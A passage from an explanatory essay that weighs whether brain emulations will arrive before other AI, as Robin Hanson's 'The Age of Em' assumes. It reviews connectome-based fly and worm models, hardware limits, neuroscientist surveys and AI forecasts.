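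Because larval zebrafish are transparent, researchers have been able to record activity across about 80 percent of the brain. They usually capture about one image a second, which is too slow to follow individual spikes in neurons that fire 40 or 50 times a second. A newer method captures 200 images a second but reaches only a quarter to a third of the brain, and its inventors have shown data from a single fish. The record for a mouse is about one million of its 70 million neurons, while a single probe in a human brain records around a hundred neurons.

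Even a complete recording of neural activity might not be enough to determine a simulation's settings, since different settings can produce the same activity. To tell the settings apart, researchers have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

Another approach is to train an artificial neural network on recordings instead of modeling the biology, much as DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on known proteins. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on data from 284 worms, and these could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the errors kept shrinking with more data as they had so far, the networks would need data from some 8,400 worms to reach about two minutes.

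Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain will never be possible. Hanson's premise could still hold without them, because engineers could learn from animals and tissue samples how a cell's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to a scan of one dead person. But nobody has yet worked out such rules for a whole animal, not even a worm.

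### A fly brain that feeds and grooms

In 2024 Philip Shiu, later a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and his colleagues turned the female fly's connectome into a running model of about 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron works like a leaky bucket. Input raises its voltage, the voltage drains away, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. Every neuron has the same threshold, leak and delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

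w(i,j) = W × A(i,j)

where A is the synapse count, positive if neuron j excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. W is one number for the whole brain, and it is the only one the researchers fitted. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 percent of its maximum.

They then activated other taste neurons in the model, and neurons that sense movement of the antennae, to see which cells would respond during feeding and grooming. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments in which they had silenced or activated the same neurons. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. The model also indicated that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which was a new finding.

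This is better than most people who worry about missing chemistry would have predicted. A model with identical neurons and one fitted number corresponds to about level 4 of the roadmap, and for these tests level 4 was nearly enough. The 91 percent needs careful interpretation, though, because a test of whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour has only two possible answers, and guessing would often be right. Mineault also notes that a fly's wiring varies little between individuals and determines much of what the brain does, whereas learning has a larger role in mammalian cortex.

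The fly model's neurons are silent until stimulated, while a real brain is always active. The model has no gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation. It falls well short of the requirements Zanichelli and colleagues list for a "minimal brain emulation".

| Feature | Minimal emulation | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete, verified connectome | Chemical synapses only |
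| Coverage | Roughly the whole body | Over 90 percent of the brain, no nerve cord |
| Cell types | Diverse, perhaps including cells that aren't neurons | Excitatory or inhibitory |
| Learning | Connections strengthen, grow and disappear | None |
| Detail within a neuron | Several compartments | A single point |
| Neuromodulators | Several systems that interact | None |
| Timing | Microseconds | Individual spikes |

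The list is a judgement, and some of it may be too strict. For example, nobody knows whether an emulation needs microsecond timing. But a worker who can't learn or remember anything couldn't keep most jobs, even in Hanson's economy of short-lived copies.

In 2026 several groups gave fly models a body. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed one walking and grooming in a physics simulator. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports 91 percent "behavior accuracy" for the Eon fly. That figure appears to be Shiu's score for a model without a body. The Eon fly can't form memories.

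Within two days of the male fly connectome's release in September, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra had it flying around in the game Minecraft, 新智元 reports. Others had it playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault checked the demos with available code and found that most didn't run a full loop from senses to muscles. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it was overtrained on one track, and it made little use of its vision. In some other demos, the connectome was irrelevant because a flexible program trained on top of it produced the behavior.

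Researchers at Janelia presented a more serious model at a neuroscience conference in Washington in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes how they connected the digital fly's motor neurons to 96 leg muscles and its sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain showed activity like that in living flies. Activating those neurons also made the digital fly turn. The team hadn't released the model by then, so outsiders couldn't check it.

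Worm models haven't got further, even though worms have far fewer neurons. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 neurons in fine detail and steers a virtual body in zigzags towards a chemical. Its builders checked only five kinds of neuron against electrical recordings, and used software to find the synapse settings that best reproduced the worm's overall activity.

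In 2020, the Allen Institute built a detailed model of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Its firing rates matched real ones fairly well, but a later study found that its electrical currents didn't match recordings. That study improved the model by changing connection strengths and adding feedback.

### Running something bigger

Researchers at Fudan University have run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on about 14,000 of the graphics chips that AI companies use. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan made up of three-millimetre cubes, and Schons says they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation shows that computers can handle that many neurons, but it shows little about whether the neurons were doing what a person's do.

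According to Schons, communication slowed the Fudan model more than arithmetic did. A simple model neuron needs few calculations. But each time it fires, the computer has to look up the strengths of its synapses and send the signal to hundreds or thousands of other neurons, many on other chips, so the chips are idle much of the time.

Memory is the other limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain simulated with simple neurons would take one to two terabytes. A single top-end chip could do the arithmetic in real time but holds only 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take four to seven chips, which would then have to exchange signals. Schons puts the practical requirement at about 20 chips for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, and AI companies already run larger clusters than that.

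Speeding up an em would make the communication problem worse. At a thousand times human speed, a signal that takes a millisecond in a brain would have to arrive within a microsecond. Light travels about 200 metres through a cable in that time, so the em's hardware would have to fit in a fairly small building.

### Levitin's ants, ten years on

Computing has advanced the most of Hanson's three technologies, at least if simple neuron models are good enough. Scanning comes next, since it now works for insect brains but is still far too expensive for human ones. Cell models have advanced the least, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better ones, ahead of hardware or algorithms.

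Levitin is still right that nobody has emulated an ant, and nobody has emulated a fly or a worm either. His inference from this is less secure, because small brains aren't always easier to emulate. Worms wriggle, air tubes in a fly's brain scatter the light that microscopes need, and fly neurons are finer than a mouse's. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

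Lack of effort doesn't adequately explain the failure to emulate the worm, though. Biologists have known its wiring for forty years, and an ordinary computer can run a model of it, but they still don't know enough about how its 300 neurons behave. To build a human em, engineers would need that knowledge for many more kinds of cell and would also have to capture what made one person good at a job. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their builders will have to combine data from many brains.

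## Forecasts: when emulation might arrive and whether AI comes first

Forecasts of human emulation mostly come from surveys, because a fly connectome doesn't show when it will arrive. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) report asking 312 neuroscientists in 2024 when it might happen. Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other 279 had work in the programme of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference.

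The researchers asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain preserved perfectly with chemicals and then deep cold. Scientists would have a full map of its structure and know how each cell type in that species behaves, but have no recordings from that animal. This is close to Hanson's method for making an em. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that somebody could, in theory, use this to create an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. With recordings from the living animal, the median rose to 62 percent.

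The respondents were more divided than a median suggests. The median estimate was 41 percent on the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from the preserved brain, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent, and few neuroscientists seem to think the chances are about even.

They also disagreed about which physical details matter. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not molecular details. But a majority thought that reading a memory would, in at least some cases, require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules. Both answers could be right, because molecules might be the best way to tell how strong a synapse is. A majority ruled out only details at the atomic level or below, so most of the dispute between Jones and Hanson remains open.

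For the dates, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. The medians were:

| Species | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150. An answer of "2125" could therefore mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

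Only 12.1 percent of the engram researchers who received the email replied, and only 7.3 percent of the COSYNE group did, despite gift cards worth $75 and $20. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so an interest in emulation probably didn't make people more likely to reply. The authors' interests are another reason for caution. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that people should abolish death. McKenzie and Kendziorra also helped write *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), which polled 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival. That paper warns that such people are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

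We can't infer from these ties which way the answers are wrong, if they are wrong. The ties may have affected the questions, which assumed ideal preservation. An enthusiast would want an earlier date than the median of 2125, although a late date matters less if brains can be preserved until then.

Hanson told Horgan that the three technologies for ems would probably be good enough "within roughly a century", which is close to the median neuroscientist's estimate. However, the survey question was about something slightly different. It concerned a single emulation, at any price, whose behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's, whereas Hanson's ems can be slightly inaccurate but must be cheap.

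### Hanson's poll of AI researchers

The emulation-first premise would still hold if emulation arrived in 2125, as long as other kinds of AI took even longer. Hanson's main evidence that they would is a poll he conducted himself.

Hanson writes in *AI Progress Estimate* that at an AI conference in 2012 he began asking people with twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. He kept asking researchers he met until 2017. He asked about each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out an area that happened to do well.

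If a field covers a share *p* of the distance in twenty years and keeps to that pace, it needs another 20/*p* − 20 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers, which work out as follows:

| Distance covered in 20 years | Subfields | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent or less | Computer-assisted training, robotic grasping, explanations people can understand | 1,980 or more |
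| 5 percent | Analogical reasoning, early human vision, big data analysis, robotics | 380 |
| 10 percent | Knowledge representation, constraint reasoning, language (2016 answer) | 180 |
| 20 percent | Language (2013 answer) | 80 |
| Already past human level | Constraint satisfaction | 0 |

From answers like these, Hanson concludes in his book that half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level. A broadly capable AI would need most of the subfields to reach that level, so it would take longer.

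Hanson asked only about fifteen people, whoever he happened to run into. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares their answers with those of 107 machine-learning researchers who were asked a similar question in 2016. Counting from 2020, the answers implied a median wait of 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 years for the larger group. Hanson suggested that his respondents' answers implied longer waits because they all had at least twenty years' experience. That explains part of the gap, since the answers of veterans in the larger survey implied 142 years, but there were only eight of them.

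Long experience in a field doesn't obviously make forecasts more accurate. If progress is speeding up, someone who averages in the slow early years will predict too late a finish. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought their field was accelerating, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's poll whose views on this are known.

The straight-line extrapolation also assumes that all the inputs to AI research keep growing as before. The price of computing had been falling about tenfold every 7.7 years. Another 372 years of that would make computing 10^48 times cheaper, well beyond what physics allows. Human-level AI probably doesn't need anywhere near that much computing. More plausibly, later progress would be faster because researchers would have far more computing power by then.

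Hanson had other reasons for expecting slow progress. A passage from *The Age of Em*, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), compares brains to cities and economies, where having many capable parts matters more than the overall design. If that is right, no single discovery will produce a mind. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson also recalls that impressive AI demonstrations persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley in the 1980s. He writes that similar demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950 without leading to human-level AI.

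J Storrs Hall, who has written books on AI, made a better prediction in a comment under Muehlhauser's post. He called the emulation-first premise "very shaky" and compared AI with aviation, which attracted almost no money until the Wright brothers showed Parisians that their machine worked. He argued that once AI started to work, money and talent would pour in and speed up progress further. That is roughly what happened with AI, and brain emulation has had no similar boom.

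### AI at the end of 2026

The poll's forecasts for language were far off. The 2013 answer implied that AI would reach human-level performance in language in the 2090s, and the 2016 answer implied the 2190s. Within ten years of the 2016 answer, language models were writing essays, translating and holding conversations on almost any subject.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI completing very large programming jobs when a computer can easily check the result. Work that is harder to check has gone less well. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts rapid revenue growth and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's evidence, but finds that AI still struggles to run a business. Software can't yet do most human jobs, so Hanson's premise hasn't been ruled out, but it is unclear whether that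 will still be true in a century.

Forecasters disagree about when AI will match people, partly because they define the milestone differently. The post from Redwood Research puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 percent. Korzekwa (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers on when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Their combined forecast, which assumes that science continues undisrupted, gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in a previous, similar survey.

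Software could do most human jobs, which would make Hanson's premise false, well before it could beat people at every possible task. Even for that stricter test, the AI researchers' date of 2047 is 28 years before the date at which the median neuroscientist gives a human emulation a 10 percent chance, so AI could arrive decades later than the researchers forecast and still come first.

Hanson would probably object that AI's ability isn't the same as its economic effect. He looks at what AI earns, and in his piece on when computers will be smarter he says its share of world income has been tiny and slow to rise. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect substantial progress in AI by 2030, yet think output and employment will stay close to their historical trends. They give an exceptionally rapid advance in AI a 14 percent chance.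 These views support a delay in AI's effects, but Hanson needs that delay to last until ems have been developed.

Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, bet Hanson money that AGI built from scratch would come before ems. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the prediction site Metaculus who would win. In October 2024, the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3 percent chance, though that is only a small crowd's opinion. A related bet is stronger evidence against him. He wagered that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and they comfortably exceeded that.

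### Would brain research produce AI first?

Even someone who distrusts forecasts of AI might doubt Hanson's assumption that ems will arrive first. To build an em, scientists have to learn how every type of brain cell processes signals and how synapses change with experience. Someone could use those findings to build an artificial mind on the same principles, without scanning anybody's brain. Emulation research could then lead to AI before anyone builds an em.

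Rafal Smigrodzki made a version of this argument to Hanson on a mailing list in 2016. He argued that a brain organizes itself, using fairly few general principles to build an enormous structure from experience, so anyone who understood those principles could build a generic mind and let it learn the rest.

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) answers with another software analogy. Programmers write readable source code, which a machine translates into object code that people mostly can't read. He imagines having dozens of decades-old financial programs, all badly tangled and all in object code. You could run them, but it would be very hard to learn from them how to write a new financial program. Hanson thinks brains are like this. He says nobody knows that a brain has only a few principles, or that it can work without "masses of other implementation details".

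Hanson bet Joshua Fox at even odds that the first AGI to dominate humans would be based on emulations, and later defended that position by comparing minds to languages and legal codes. Languages and legal codes have adapted to so much around them that people almost always modify an old one instead of designing a new one. A mind is at least as intricate, and the economy has adapted to human minds in particular. An em inherits all of that detail, whereas an AI's designers have to reinvent it.

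The reply to Smigrodzki is partly right. Biologists have long had the worm's wiring without learning from it how to design a better worm. But engineers didn't need that kind of knowledge to build modern AI. They wrote relatively short programs that trained models on huge amounts of text, which recorded a great deal of what people have worked out. A language model thus acquires from human writing some of the detail that Hanson wanted to copy from brains. So the reply was wrong about where AI would come from, and Smigrodzki's idea of a few principles plus a lot of learning describes AI rather well, whether or not it also describes brains.

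### If ems come second

In a blog post a few years after the book, Hanson argued that ems could matter even if AI had already taken most jobs. He began with ordinary technologies, noting that asphalt roads carry far more traffic than gravel ones, but people still wear wool despite newer fabrics. He reasoned that an old technology survives when the new one's advantage varies widely between uses relative to its average size.

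The share of tasks that ems could do more cheaply than AI depends on AI's average cost advantage and how much that advantage varies between tasks. As a made-up example, suppose AI does the average task for a tenth of what an em would charge, and the ratio varies between tasks on a bell curve with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Ems would still be cheaper on about 16 percent of tasks. If AI's average advantage were a thousandfold, with the same variation, ems would be cheaper on about 0.1 percent.

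Hanson expects the variation to be large because mental work includes many kinds of task. He thinks human workers are threatened because brains are stuck with biological hardware while computers keep improving. Ems would avoid this problem because they would run on the same hardware as AI. They would also be much cheaper than people, so they could take back jobs that people had lost to software. He says the book would still be fairly relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of world income soon after they appeared.

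This argument led Hanson to raise the odds that the book will be a useful guide from its original figure to 80 percent. The new estimate applies only once ems are as cheap as the median human worker. It is the chance that, at some point during the economy's next D doublings, em work will earn more than X percent of world income and the book will describe that period well. Hanson gives no values for D or X, and whether ems will become that cheap is one of the main things in doubt. The 80 percent therefore doesn't measure confidence in the emulation-first premise, which Hanson largely gives up with the fallback.

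The fallback has its own problem with cost. According to the AI news aggregator PulseAugur, djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2026 that emulation was unlikely to compete with AI systems. By rough arithmetic, Schons's figure of 20,000 chips for a human brain, at about $2 per chip per hour, comes to $40,000 for an hour of an em's time. That alone needn't worry Hanson, because prices fall. At the old rate of a tenfold drop every 7.7 years, the em would cost $40 an hour after 23 years.

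But cheaper chips help AI just as much. If one copy of a large AI model needs ten chips, the hardware for one em could run 2,000 copies of the model. Using the same hardware removes the em's disadvantage only if ems and AI need similar amounts of it. Today's AI chips also get much of their speed from circuits that multiply large tables of numbers, and brain models can make little use of those circuits.

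Hanson's scenario could still hold in two cases. Em builders might find that most of a brain's detail is unnecessary and make the model much smaller. Or AI might do some tasks badly at any price, however many copies one could run. Running a business might be such a task now, but it would have to remain one until ems arrived. Otherwise ems would mostly get work from customers who wanted a human mind, or a particular person, for its own sake. Such jobs could well exist, but it's hard to see them adding up to the economy in the book.

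### Whether AI could bring ems forward

Emulation may arrive before 2125, the neuroscientists' median forecast, if AI takes over much of the research. Tracing software has already cut the time people spend correcting maps of neurons, and better AI could eliminate most of the remaining time. AI could also design experiments and fit cell models to the results.

Other steps can't go much faster, however good the software is. People or robots still have to slice, stain and photograph the tissue. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. To learn how synapses change over weeks, researchers have to observe them for that long. They would also want to test the whole process on mice before killing a person to scan their brain. With very capable AI and billions of dollars, all this might take a year or several years instead of a century.

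That would make ems more feasible, but it wouldn't support Hanson's premise that they come before AI, because an AI able to do nearly all of neuroscience could probably do most other desk jobs too. For ems to come first, AI would have to be very good at the parts of neuroscience that hold emulation back while staying poor at most other work. Tracing software is specialized in this way, but it does a single task, and working out how living cells learn is a much broader problem.

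Hanson now expects AI sooner than he did in the book, but still later than most forecasters do. In the book, he put it two to four centuries away. In 2019, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was at least a century away, perhaps several. In a later piece on when computers will be smarter, written after GPT-3 appeared, he gives a median of 2150 for human-level AI and is "pretty sure" it won't come within thirty years. He also calls emulation only "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first, whereas in the book he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems appeared. He hasn't abandoned the scenario, and in 2026 he gave a talk in Puerto Rico under the book's full title.
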